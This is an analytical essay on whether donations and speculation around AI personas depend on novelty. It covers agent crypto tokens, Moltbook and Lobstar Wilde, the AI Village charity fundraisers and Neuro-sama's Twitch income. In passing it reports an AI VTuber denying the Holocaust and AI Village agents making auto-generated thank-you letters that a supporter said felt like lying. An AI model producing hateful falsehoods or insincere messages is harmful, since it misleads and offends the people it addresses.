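Memecoins are a better benchmark because they are just as speculative as agent tokens but have no AI theme. According to CoinGecko's *2025 State of Memecoins Report* (2025), their combined market capitalisation fell 69%, from $150.6 billion in December 2024 to $47.2 billion in November 2025. Nearly half of the remaining value was in Dogecoin, an old and relatively stable coin. Without it, the ten largest memecoin categories fell 77%, from $81.5 billion to $19.1 billion.

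The Block's *Memecoin index plunges 90% as crypto markets retreat* (2025) covers a period closer to the agent crash. The index had risen about 550% between the start of 2024 and its peak that December, but by mid-March 2025 it was only 67% above where it started. So $100 had become $650 and then $167, a fall of 74%. (The 90% in the title is roughly the share of the gains that disappeared.)

The agent sector fell 77.5% over roughly the same months. Relative to the memecoin index, agents lost only about 12% (0.225 ÷ 0.257 ≈ 0.88), compared with 77% or more in the table above. The comparison is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the agent total includes tokens launched during the period. Some coins, such as Fartcoin, also count as both agent tokens and memecoins. But AI-themed memecoins were worth about $11 billion at the start of January, according to ForkLog, so they made up too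 little of the memecoin market to have caused its entire decline.

Individual coins from earlier fads did just as badly. FXStreet's *Celebrity meme coins lose their shine* (2024) reports that coins celebrities promoted in June 2024 had fallen 94% on average from their all-time highs by late July. Agent tokens fell 93% by the same measure, but the celebrity coins had no AI component and fell before the 2025 crash. Most fad coins apparently lose nearly all their value, as agent tokens did.

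Celebrity coins and AI-agent tokens may both have fallen because they were novelties and people got bored. If so, people tired of this kind of gambling in general, and an AI that raised money in some other way might not have the same problem.

Yearly returns for 2025 show a similar pattern. *Major Crypto Narratives Record -77% to +186% Returns in 2025* (Lim, 2025) averaged the returns of the ten largest tokens in each category and found a 50% loss for the broad category of AI tokens. Memecoins lost 32%, Solana tokens 64% and gaming tokens 75%. Tokens of networks that pay people to run physical equipment, such as wireless hotspots, lost the most, at 77%.

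The memecoin average of −32% understates how far most large memecoins fell. Every large memecoin except Ribbita lost between 45% and 83%, so Ribbita must have more than doubled to bring the average up that far. Ribbita comes from the agent platform Virtuals, so at least one agent-branded token did very well in 2025. It seems to be one of the ten agents in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, which reports that it peaked in October 2024 at a capitalisation of $428,160. That can't be right for a coin that was among the largest memecoins fourteen months later.

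A more careful comparison than any of these would use a synthetic control, a combination of non-AI memecoins chosen to match the path of agent tokens before the crash. Even that would isolate only the part of the fall specific to AI agents, without separating lost novelty from crowding, disappointment and distrust.

### Crowding, weak products and lost trust

The supply of new coins was very large by January 2025. CoinGecko counted an average of 35,500 launches a day on the main launch sites in late 2024, and a peak of 73,700 in January.

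Crowding explains falling prices for individual coins much better than it explains a fall in the sector's total value. If traders had only spread the same money over more agents, the total would have stayed near $20 billion while the average value per agent fell. Instead, the total fell by 43.5% in about a week, and the number of agents on Cookie.fun grew by only 11% over a slightly longer period. Money must have left agent tokens altogether, or at least stopped coming in.

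Some of it may have gone to other new coins. Donald Trump's team launched a memecoin on 18 January, according to DL News' *2025 in memecoins*, and CoinGecko blames that coin and one associated with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for the wider memecoin slump. But agent tokens had started falling more than a week before Trump's coin launched.

New tokens in general did badly that year. Blockworks' *The year new tokens died* (2025) cites a count of 117 tokens launched in 2025, in which the median token was down 71% from its value at listing and only 17 were above their launch price. The 93% figure measures the fall from the peak, so the comparable figure for these tokens would be higher than 71%.

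The agents were also not very good. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that only three of the ten agents in its broad survey traded with pooled money. Yu, Zhao and Sui couldn't tell whether an AI or a person had started each of those trades. The Virtuals team told them that most agents on its platform were basic, and the Eliza team conceded that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

Buyers could already have known at the top of the market that the products were weak. Blockworks wrote in January that the sector rested on promised rather than current usefulness, and the venture capitalist Haseeb Qureshi had just called most agents "chatbots with memecoins attached". The weakness of the products therefore explains why prices had so far to fall, but not why they started falling on 6 January.

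Weak products and fading novelty can also be linked causes. Qureshi, who runs the crypto fund Dragonfly, argued this in a thread reported in The Defiant's *AI Memecoin Craze Will End in a Year*. He compared the chatbots to an elephant that paints. The first time people see it, the novelty makes them overlook how bad the picture is, but by the thousandth time it no longer does. If he is right, an agent that was good at something could keep its audience after the novelty had gone.

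Insider selling and lost trust are harder to measure. CoinGecko describes traders who use bots to buy a coin in its first seconds, and insiders who buy through many wallets to fake public demand. The huge share of gains that went to a few wallets could have come from these practices or from a few gamblers who happened to buy early. Because the wallets are anonymous, it is hard to tell which.

By late 2025, investors' mood had soured. Bloomberg Law describes small investors leaving with heavy losses and a feeling that the game was rigged. CoinGecko found that visits to its memecoin pages fell 81.6% over the year. Ghosh reports an estimate by 10x Research that smaller cryptocurrencies would have been worth $800 billion more if retail investors, especially in South Korea, had not turned to shares. These investors seem to have given up on this kind of gambling altogether, so it is hard to tell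 whether they had also lost interest in AI agents.

Interest in AI agents apparently held up better than interest in memecoins. CryptoPotato's *Meme Coins Dominate 2025 Again, But AI Agents Are Closing In Fast* (2025) summarises CoinGecko data in which memecoins' share of investor attention fell from 31% to 25% during the year, while AI agents' share rose sharply. Attention to agents could still have fallen in absolute terms if total attention shrank. But if buyers had tired of agents in particular, the agents' share would probably have fallen.

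These causes lead to different predictions. If boredom was the main cause, a truly new kind of AI persona should be able to raise money again, even from the same buyers. If buyers left because insiders had cheated them, they would probably distrust a new persona too, however original. If the wider market was the main cause, ordinary personas could do well in the next boom.

The collapse looks mostly like the end of a memecoin boom. Agent tokens fell earlier and more sharply in January than the market can explain, but over the following months they did only a little worse than other memecoins. Lost novelty may explain part of that difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, and the fall alone is weak evidence that people had paid for novelty.

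### Common among traders, rare elsewhere

The timing also counts against the sceptical argument, because prices fell sharply in January 2025, when hardly anybody was using agents in everyday life. *Predictions for AI in 2025*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes systems of several AI models working together on a problem as something people would only start to see that year.

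Agents that handle money took longer still. In *2026 predictions*, written at the end of 2025, Qureshi (2025) expected that AI agents would "still not be" spending any meaningful money in 2026. The forecast may prove wrong, but the word "still" shows that he didn't think they were doing so already. Everyday familiarity with agents therefore cannot have caused the crash a year earlier.

The buyers of these tokens were crypto traders who spent a lot of time on X, not the general public. They had seen a great many bots by January, and a chatbot with a coin had become ordinary to them within three months.

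This reply seems right, but it defends only a narrower version of the argument, in which payments shrink as a particular audience sees more agents. That version is much less useful for predicting the future. An AI persona that appealed to football fans or churchgoers would reach people who had never seen one, so the boredom of crypto traders would hardly matter. But those audiences don't routinely gamble on jokes, so the persona might receive much less money for that reason.

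Another possible reply is that traders look ahead. Someone who expects agents to be everywhere next year might sell this year, before other buyers lose interest, so prices could fall before agents become familiar. But there is little sign that traders thought this way in early January, since most published forecasts were very optimistic.

### What forecasters expected

Even after the first crash, Blockworks predicted that agents would continue to dominate 2025. It cited a projection by David Nage, of the crypto investment firm Arca, that the sector would reach $93 billion to $170 billion. Another forecaster gave an optimistic case of $250 billion, assuming that the whole crypto market would grow by 40% and that AI coins would make up 5% of it. Agent tokens made up 0.34% at the time, so their share would have had to grow about fifteenfold. Within months, the sector was worth $4.4 billion,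 about a twentieth of Nage's low estimate.

Guy Turner, founder of the crypto media company Coin Bureau, argued after prices fell that agent tokens could recover and even reach new highs with the right catalyst. CoinGecko recorded a small comeback for AI memecoins in mid-2025, led by Fartcoin, but the memecoin market as a whole ended the year far below its peak.

Qureshi's forecast was better than most. In his thread of New Year's Eve 2024, he predicted that the craze would grow through 2025 and end suddenly, but not before 2026. The Block's *Dragonfly partner predicts 'AI agent' craze will continue throughout 2025* (2025) gives his reasoning that chatbots would by then be so common that people would turn against them and prefer human creators.

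He correctly predicted that the craze would end abruptly, but his date was about a year too late. The sector peaked four days after The Block's report. This error also counts against his explanation, which was that novelty would wear off slowly as chatbots spread, and that crypto traders in particular take a while to get bored of new things. Either traders got bored far faster than an experienced investor in the field expected, or they sold for some other reason before they got bored.

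## Money drawn by AI personas after the fall

Large sums reached AI personas again after the collapse, mostly during four weeks in early 2026. The tokens associated with them peaked at a small fraction of GOAT's value, but the gap is much smaller if we count what the agents' wallets received. Outside crypto, a group of AI agents that had raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 raised about a quarter as much when it tried again a year later.

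### Rebounds in 2025

Agent tokens recovered a little in mid-2025 without a new persona driving the recovery. CoinGecko recorded a small comeback among AI memecoins, led by Fartcoin, which had come out of Truth Terminal's posts the previous autumn. So an old joke can attract traders again, at least when prices are rising. Truth Terminal's keepers had sold about three quarters of the bot's Fartcoin in January, so most of the gains from the rebound would have gone to other people.

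Virtuals, the platform for launching agents, also had a better year than most. One of its tokens, Ribbita, was the only large memecoin to do well in 2025. But people who buy a platform's own token are betting on the platform's business, and no particular agent receives anything.

The same goes for the tokens related to x402, the standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, that traders bought in autumn 2025. A payment standard has no character for people to like or send money to, so even a large rise in these tokens would reflect expectations for agent commerce and show very little about gifts to personas.

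### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Matt Schlicht, an American tech entrepreneur, launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It is a discussion site like Reddit, but only AI agents may post and humans can only watch. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software by the developer Peter Steinberger that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. OpenClaw was earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which is why many of the tokens that followed had crustacean names.

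In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts collected about five days after Moltbook's launch. Agents wrote a great deal about their own identity and consciousness. Two copies of Claude had covered similar ground in the Infinite Backrooms in 2024, but Moltbook was much larger, with over 2.6 million registered agents listed by 12 February.

Traders quickly bid up a memecoin called MOLT. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* gives its peak market capitalisation as $93 million. CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price* shows a high of $0.00115 on 30 January, two days after its low, which implies a capitalisation of $115 million for the 100 billion tokens in existence. By Monday 2 February, MOLT had fallen 75%. Later in 2026 its capitalisation was about $209,000, 99.8% below the high.

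ChainCatcher's *Data* reports that MOLT jumped from about $8.5 million to $25 million within about twenty minutes of Marc Andreessen's account following Moltbook's on X. The follow probably explains only part of the coin's rise. ChainCatcher also gives a 24-hour rise of 1,800%, which means the coin had already gone up nearly sevenfold before the follow. Andreessen had given Truth Terminal $50,000 in 2024, but this time he only followed the account.

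It is unclear whether anyone at Moltbook made money from MOLT. DL News could not confirm that the Moltbook team had launched it, and neither could The Defiant in *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. CoinDesk (2026) describes all the Moltbook memecoins as unaffiliated, but adds that Moltbook's X account reportedly claimed the trading fees from a second coin, MOLTBOOK.

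Those fees matter more in 2026 than they did in 2024. On some launch sites, every trade in a coin carries a small fee, which the coin's creator can direct to someone else's wallet. A stranger can therefore give an agent a share of every future trade without spending anything.

On 26 January, a stranger launched a token called CLAWD and directed all of its trading fees to an AI agent belonging to Austin Griffith, a member of the Ethereum Foundation. The agent, which builds crypto applications and has its own wallet, had appeared a day earlier. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had created the token. By 3 February, CLAWD was the most traded token on Clanker, the launch site where most of this activity took place.

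Steinberger says in Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* that he will never launch a coin. He calls every project that claims his involvement a scam and refuses to accept fees. Someone else had launched a coin about his software on Solana, and it fell 96% in 24 hours.

Doubts about authenticity arose around the time MOLT crashed. The Defiant reports that a security flaw exposed about 1.5 million of the keys that agents used to post, so humans could have impersonated bots. A security firm also found that one bot had registered more than 500,000 accounts. If Moltbook never removed them, those accounts made up about a fifth of the 2.6 million.

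The October 2024 typo had raised similar doubts about Truth Terminal, but GOAT recovered most of its loss after Ayrey explained the mistake, while MOLT recovered only some of its losses. MOLT's buyers may have cared about real AI authorship as much as GOAT's did, but a coin that has risen several thousand percent in days can also crash without bad news.

### Lobstar Wilde

The closest successor to Truth Terminal appeared three weeks later. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw and gave it an X account and a wallet. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February that he had put $50,000 worth of SOL into the wallet and told the agent to make no mistakes. Its goal was to become a millionaire. (These are the numbers in the popular but false story about Truth Terminal, in which the bot traded Andreessen's $50,000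 into $1 million.)

Soon after the launch, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR and sent the agent 5% of the supply. Trading fees also went to its wallet. Thousands of people followed the account within hours, and the agent began sending small amounts of LOBSTAR, usually with an insult, to people who asked for help.

One user replied that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (a little over $300) for treatment. The agent sent him all of its tokens, about 53 million.

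Pash later explained how this happened. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving the recent conversation. After the restart, the agent still had the files describing its personality and habits, but not its memory of the tokens it had received. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, saw about 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

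SolanaFloor values the transfer at about $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000. The two figures may come from different moments, since the price was moving quickly. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* reports $450,000 and says the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, which must be an error, because the coin that soared was LOBSTAR.

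The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, which is 9% of the $441,000 paper value, or 16% of Sikder's lower figure. A gift's paper value can rarely be compared with an actual sale like this. Under the simple pool rule, the 9% share implies that the pool held only about 5.3 million tokens and $44,000 when he started selling. He may also have sold clumsily, but 5% of a coin's supply is a lot to sell that quickly.

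The mistake made the agent much more famous. LOBSTAR reached a market capitalisation of about $13 million within 24 hours, and people traded $42 million worth of it. By the end of the weekend, the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, thanks to trading fees and renewed interest. The agent was also paying people about $500 each in tokens to write poems or visit landmarks. CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* dates the coin's high to 23 February, at a price that implies a market capitalisation of $15.3 million, and shows the price 98% lower about four months later.

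Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Pash's account is detailed and plausible, but the accident greatly benefited the coin, and outsiders can't rule out a stunt.

### Comparing the peaks and the receipts

The table sets these cases beside GOAT.

| Token | Date and what was new | Peak market capitalisation | Days from launch to peak | Fall to half the peak | What the agent or its controller received | Crypto market |
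| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT | October 2024, a bot promoting a coin based on its own mock religion | $1.3 billion | More than 14 | Within three months of launch | GOAT worth $635,000 on paper by day 5 | Memecoins rising fast |
| CLAWD (Solana) | January 2026, popular free agent software | Not reported | Not reported | Fell 96% in one day | Nothing, since Steinberger refused fees | Weak after a 69% fall in memecoins |
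| CLAWD (Base) | January 2026, an agent that builds crypto applications | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | All trading fees, amount not reported | Weak |
| MOLT | January 2026, a social network for AI agents | $93 million to $115 million | About 2 | Within 3 days of the peak | Nothing confirmed | Weak |
| LOBSTAR | February 2026, an agent spending from its own wallet | $13 million to $15 million | About 3 | Within four months | 5% of the supply, plus fees of perhaps $250,000 | Weak |

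The peaks shrank. MOLT's peak was 7% to 9% of GOAT's, and LOBSTAR's was about 1%. The 69% fall in the memecoin market explains part of the difference. If GOAT's peak had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $400 million, and MOLT's peak was roughly a quarter of that.

A weak market doesn't always keep an AI coin from rising. Fortune (2024) reported that Fartcoin nearly doubled during a week in December 2024 when other memecoins had their largest sell-off of the year. Market conditions therefore probably don't fully explain the smaller peaks of 2026.

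Audience size doesn't explain the gap between GOAT and MOLT either. DL News counted 217,000 followers for Moltbook's X account, almost twice the 113,000 that Truth Terminal had in October 2024. If a larger audience were enough to draw more money, MOLT should have done better than GOAT in a comparable market. But follower counts are a crude measure, and many of Moltbook's followers had probably come to look at a website rather than to buy anything.

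MOLT also peaked much faster than GOAT, which was still rising after two weeks, while MOLT was finished in about two days. Traders who had held GOAT too long in 2024 had good reason to sell earlier the next time, and when many people do that, the peak comes sooner and is lower. If that happened with MOLT, the payments shrank because buyers had learned how these episodes end, and they may have found the bots as interesting as before.

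The amounts the agents received fell much less than their tokens' peak capitalisations did. In the first few days, Lobstar Wilde received about $290,000, made up of about $250,000 in its wallet beyond what Pash had put in and $40,000 that a buyer paid for the tokens it gave away. Truth Terminal's wallet was worth $656,000 on paper five days after GOAT appeared, when GOAT's capitalisation was above $300 million. LOBSTAR's capitalisation was about 4% of that, but Lobstar Wilde received at least 40% as much as Truth Terminal.

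The fees account for most of this. Fees of $250,000 would be 0.6% of the $42 million in trades that SolanaFloor reports for one day, so the figure is believable. If the fees arrive in an established currency like SOL, the agent can also spend them without crashing its own coin. Some of the $300,000 may have been in LOBSTAR, in which case the agent could have raised less than that in cash. Truth Terminal still did far better over the longer run, since its keepers sold Fartcoin worth about $22 million at the market price.

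### Whether each wave needed a new first

Moltbook was new, and Schlicht promoted it that way, so MOLT is consistent with a large novelty premium. Lobstar Wilde is harder for the sceptic to explain. It fits the definition suggested earlier, "a chatbot with a public account, a wallet and a comic personality", so by that standard it is a recurrence, sixteen months after Truth Terminal and a year after the crash.

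Before the accident, strangers had already created the coin, sent the agent 5% of it and given it thousands of followers. The tokens were worth between $250,000 and $441,000 on paper when the agent lost them. A sceptic could argue that the accident was the real attraction, since no bot had publicly given away a fortune by mistake before, but that would not explain the earlier interest.

A better reply is that Lobstar Wilde could sign its own transactions, while Truth Terminal could not, so people waiting for an AI that controlled its own money might have seen it as the first. I don't think that settles the matter, because most of the early followers seem to have come for rudeness, lobster jokes and quick profits, as they would for any memecoin persona. OpenClaw was also in the news that month, which would have helped any agent built with it.

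Coins with no AI connection provide a comparison for these sums. Fortune (2026) reports that after the singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, traders launched a batch of coins using variations of her name. One of the best-performing coins reached nearly $480,000 within hours, then fell below $180,000 as insiders sold. LOBSTAR's peak was about 30 times higher than that coin's. The two cases are six months apart, but an AI persona with an unfolding story could apparently still attract far more speculation in 2026 than the death of a world-famous singer.

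### A charity fundraiser, repeated

Token prices reflect both interest in the agent and the hope of reselling the token. Charity donors have nothing to resell, so donations to the AI Village's fundraising help separate the two.

The AI Village is a project of AI Digest, based on an idea by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared chat room, and the public can watch them work. The first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents started on this goal and human visitors chatted with them throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including setting up a donation page, running a Twitter account and sending a press release.

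The agents advertised their own novelty. The JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* calls the campaign "first-of-its-kind" and invites donors to join a "pioneering" effort. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, their final appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 17 supporters for the first charity and nine for the second.

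On 2 April 2026, the anniversary of the launch, the organisers gave a team of newer agents the same goal. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that the agents raised $510 from 17 donors, this time for Doctors Without Borders.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Length of campaign | 38 days | 23 days |
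| Raised per day | $52 | $22 |

The total fell by 74%. The second campaign was also shorter, and the amount raised per day fell by a less dramatic 58%.

Better AI did not help bring in more money. The 2026 agents made a 29-page website, two videos, a trivia game and a memory game, and wrote a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. The result is some evidence that greater capability will not make up for lost novelty in later personas, although nobody had trained these agents to win an audience.

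In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall in donations mainly to a loss of human interest. Viewers were the main source of donations in 2025, but fewer people followed along in 2026, partly because the organisers had closed the chat room to humans. She also cites fading novelty, since many people now use agents at work and an AI-run fundraiser is less surprising.

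Other things changed as well. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), one of the agents, explains that the organisers had banned unsolicited outreach to humans. The agents could request exceptions through an approval tool, but it broke on the first day. They spent much of their effort promoting the fundraiser to other AI agents, who presumably had no money to donate. GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten Twitter followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds.

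The agents also had the wrong target for nearly two weeks. They believed the 2025 team had raised only $232, and had been celebrating beating that total when an organiser corrected them.

The choice of charity could matter too. The 2025 charities were favourites of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually likely to follow an AI experiment. In 2026, the organisers suggested Doctors Without Borders, a widely recognised charity that people can support in many other ways.

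The second campaign had 35% fewer donors, and the average gift fell by 61%. If the only cause were lost viewers, I would expect the average gift to stay about the same, so the drop fits fading novelty somewhat better. With so few donors, though, a single generous viewer could have produced the difference. One gift of $500 in 2025 would have raised that year's average from about $59 to $76.

The notes that donors left in 2026 are mostly affectionate. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), one person calls the agents precious, another has written them a poem, and a third says that anything that thinks is his brother. Only one visible note clearly praises the agents for doing something new, calling them "the trailblazers of a great experiment". Evidently some people will give money to AI agents because they like them, even a year after the first such fundraiser. But the notes come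 only from donors, so they can't be used to measure how many other people had lost interest.

The agents made a tool that generated thank-you letters, and their most active supporter complained that it felt like lying because the thanks did not come from the agents themselves.

*Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, the charity's page on the same donation site, lists the AI Village fundraiser beside an ordinary one run by a small media group, which serves as a rough benchmark. In their second year, the agents raised $505 from 16 supporters, about half as much as the media group, which raised $1,050 from 15.

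### Diminishing returns or a lottery

These cases may show that the public is gradually getting tired of AI personas, so that each new one is likely to draw less money, or that windfalls will continue and go to whichever agent happens to catch people's attention that month.

The falling peaks support the first reading only weakly, because there are very few of them. MOLT and LOBSTAR appeared within weeks of each other and both owed a lot to OpenClaw, so they belong to one wave. That leaves two waves, one in 2024 and one in 2026.

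A simple model shows how easily luck could produce such a drop. Suppose that half as many coins reach any given value as reach half that value, so that 100 coins reach $1 million, 50 reach $2 million and so on. Suppose also that both waves have the same number of coins and that buyers are equally keen each time. The chance that the best coin of the second wave reaches no more than a fraction *r* of the best coin of the first is then:

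chance = r ÷ (1 + r)

(Under this rule, multiplying every value in the second wave by 1/r is the same as giving that wave 1/r times as many coins. The first wave's chance of still having the biggest coin is its share of the enlarged total, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/r), or r ÷ (1 + r).)

Adjusted for the market, MOLT's peak was about 23% of GOAT's. If nothing had changed, the chance of a decline this size would be 19%. Without the adjustment, the chance is about 7%. The decline is therefore only somewhat surprising. We also chose GOAT as the starting point because it was so successful, and an extraordinary result is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

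The charity result is better evidence for diminishing returns because the organisers repeated the same task and there was no resale market. But they repeated it only once, and several things changed at the same time.

I suspect both readings are partly right. The novelty premium is probably below 90%, given Lobstar Wilde's receipts, but above zero, given the smaller peaks and donations. An unusual persona can still receive a few hundred thousand dollars, though these windfalls seem to be smaller than they were in 2024, partly because of the weaker market.

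Most entrants win almost nothing. On 2 February 2026 alone, people and bots created 21,870 tokens on Clanker. A related site, Clawnch, let agents launch their own tokens and keep trading fees. The Defiant reports that by 3 February Clawnch had produced more than 8,600 tokens and agents had earned over $1.3 million, or about $150 per token. The typical agent probably earned far less, because trading usually concentrates on a few coins. The Clawnch figure is useful because it includes the failures, and it comes from a week when interest in AI agents was exceptionally high.

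Some of that money may not have come from outsiders. In wash trading, someone buys and sells with himself to make a coin look popular. The fees make this expensive for most people, but an agent's owner who also receives the fees gets back much of what he pays. Wash trading may also have inflated the headline trading figures. LOBSTAR's volume in one day was more than three times its market capitalisation, which could be due to wash trading or to a frenzy of real trading.

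In the best-documented cases, outsiders launched the tokens without the agents' involvement. An agent can try to be entertaining, but it also needs a stranger to make a coin about it and share the proceeds. Griffith's agent got all the fees from its coin because it was set up that way by one anonymous person, who could have kept them all.

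## AI performers with a regular paying audience

Neuro-sama is an AI character that plays games, sings and chats on the streaming site Twitch. It first spoke to viewers in December 2022, eighteen months before Truth Terminal appeared. In its latest yearly fundraising marathon, it reached about twice as many subscriptions as in the previous one. If people pay AI personas mainly for their novelty, Neuro-sama's income should have been shrinking by now.

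### Subscriptions, tips, sponsorship and royalties

Regular audience income is money that a performer repeatedly receives from an audience or from those who want to reach it. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, viewers tip during a show, brands pay for a mention, and musicians collect royalties when people play their songs.

A windfall often comes all at once from one or two people, as Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal did. Regular income comes in small amounts over years from many people who get something in return, so a performer loses little money when one fan gets bored and leaves.

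These kinds of income differ in how well they measure interest in AI. A brand that sponsors an AI influencer is buying access to followers, so a few marketing managers could end most of the influencer's income even if the followers stayed just as interested. Someone who streams a song by an AI musician may not know or care how it was made, in which case the royalty reflects the music more than the persona. Subscriptions and tips for a character that everyone knows is an AI are the best test of whether the interest lasts.

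### How the show works

Neuro-sama's creator is a British programmer who goes by Vedal. In 2018 he built a bot that could play the rhythm game osu! but couldn't talk. He streamed it for about a month in 2019 and gained around 3,000 followers. On 19 December 2022 he relaunched it with a language model, a synthetic voice and a cartoon avatar, and within ten days it was averaging over 2,000 viewers.

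VTubers are performers who stream through an animated avatar. Most are humans whose movements drive the avatar. For Neuro-sama, a language model writes the replies to viewers' messages and a speech program reads them aloud. The channel also has a second AI character, Evil Neuro, presented as Neuro-sama's twin sister.

Vedal does much of the work. He upgrades the software, plans the schedule and often appears on stream as a turtle who bickers with the character. After Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023, which most people attributed to the character's remark denying the Holocaust, he tightened the filters on its speech. Other people design the avatars, write the songs and appear as guests.

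### Three birthday marathons

The channel begins a subathon on each anniversary of the relaunch. This is a marathon stream that viewers can prolong by buying month-long subscriptions, either for themselves or as gifts. The three subathons so far have been roughly the same event, and the table below compares the last two.

Much of the buying happens during Hype Trains, which start when support for a channel surges. Viewers then have five minutes to buy enough subscriptions and Bits, Twitch's currency for tips, to reach the next level (Iyer, 2025, *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again*). Reaching it restarts the timer, and each level costs more than the last.

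| Subathon | Peak active subscriptions | Largest Hype Train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Roughly 160,000 to 180,000 | Level 111: 84,904 subscriptions, 1,201,225 Bits |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 343,215 | Level 126: 126,273 subscriptions, 1,194,921 Bits |

The peak for the earlier of the two is inferred from the channel's seventh-place finish on Twitch's all-time list, between streamers with about 159,000 and 180,000.

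The level 111 train beat the level 106 record that the human streamer PirateSoftware had set the previous April, according to Streams Charts. PCGamesN credits the game Valorant with helping, and a Valorant promotion added over 18,000 gift subscriptions. The promotion had ended by the next winter, when viewers bought 118,989 subscriptions during a train on 23 December and 126,273 during another on 5 January. These totals were 40% and 49% higher than the previous year's record, while the number of Bits hardly changed.

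Tubefilter (2026) reports just over 160,000 active subscriptions after the January train. That count is probably from December, because the two trains alone sold about 245,000 subscriptions, all of which would still have been active.

Human streamers' marathons also grew in these years, so AI does not account for all of the increase. The peak for Ironmouse, a human VTuber, rose 82% in two years, from 171,818 subscriptions in 2022 to 205,488 in 2023 and about 313,000 in 2024. Neuro-sama's peak grew faster, roughly doubling in one year.

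Unlike Vedal's marathon, the AI Village's charity appeal raised less in its second year, but its organisers had cut the agents off from most human contact. Vedal kept the same character and spent the year between marathons expanding its audience.

### Mostly gifts

Few of these subscriptions are steady monthly income. Vedal987's channel went from about 7,500 subscriptions to over 150,000 in five days, according to Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. About 158,000 of the 162,000 subscriptions it then had, or 98%, were gifts.

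Human streamers can also receive large numbers of gifted subscriptions. Dot Esports reported that 75,228 of Ironmouse's 95,443 subscriptions were gifts at one point in an earlier marathon, while the other channels in the top five had between 3,800 and 6,200 gifts each. One person can buy hundreds of gifts, so Neuro-sama may have far fewer paying viewers than subscriptions.

Gift subscriptions also lapse quickly. Aggregoctt's *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* gives a later count of 75,491. That is 78% below the peak, and the count may still have been falling.

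Vedal hasn't published his income. Futurism's *The Most Popular Streamer on Twitch Is Now an AI Construct* cites an estimate by the gaming site Dexerto that the channel was making at least $400,000 a month when it had 165,268 subscriptions. That works out to about $2.42 per subscription, roughly half the $5 price.

At that rate, 7,500 subscriptions held for a year would bring in about $220,000. The third subathon lasted only 22 days, so nearly all the subscriptions sold during it were still active at the end. That suggests sales of about 336,000 (343,215 − 7,500), worth roughly $800,000. By these rough estimates, the three-week subathon brought in nearly four times as much as a year of ordinary subscriptions.

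The total of about $1 million excludes tips, sponsorship, merchandise and Neuro-sama's channels on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, so the character's actual income is probably higher. Even so, Truth Terminal's keepers sold Fartcoin worth about $22 million at the market price in a single deal, which is more than Neuro-sama would earn from subscriptions in twenty years at this rate.

Vedal, rather than the fans, may have limited how much was given in January 2026. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record* quotes him telling viewers that they had given "more than we need", while Evil Neuro, in character, begged for more time on the clock. A performer without such scruples could presumably have continued until fans were unable or unwilling to give more.

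### What the fans are buying

For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), Ye, Chen and colleagues surveyed 334 Neuro-sama fans, interviewed 12 and analysed chat logs from eight of Neuro-sama's streams. They compared these with chat logs from two human VTubers with a similar style, Filian and Camila.

In the survey, 42% of fans had paid at some point. Of those who had, 81% gave affection for Neuro-sama as a main reason and 77% wanted to support Vedal and his work. Respondents were recruited largely from fan groups, and more than three quarters watched at least three times a week. Among everyone who chatted during the eight streams, only 1.59% bought a highlighted message, though the shares for the human VTubers were lower, at 1.18% and 0.83%.

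Viewers used these paid messages in an unusual way. Ye and colleagues gave an AI model a one-minute clip around each message and had it judge whether the sender was trying to steer the show or was reacting to it. For Neuro-sama, 85% of messages tried to steer, for instance by asking what the character remembered about the sender. For the human VTubers, over half were reactions, such as wishing the streamer luck. (A researcher checked 50 of the labels and agreed with all of them.)

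This helps explain why payments could outlast novelty. Someone who pays to ask a question and gets a funny answer has bought a small service, which can be as enjoyable the hundredth time as the first. About 90% of the fans surveyed said the unpredictable atmosphere was important in attracting them, and a show can stay unpredictable for years after it stops being new.

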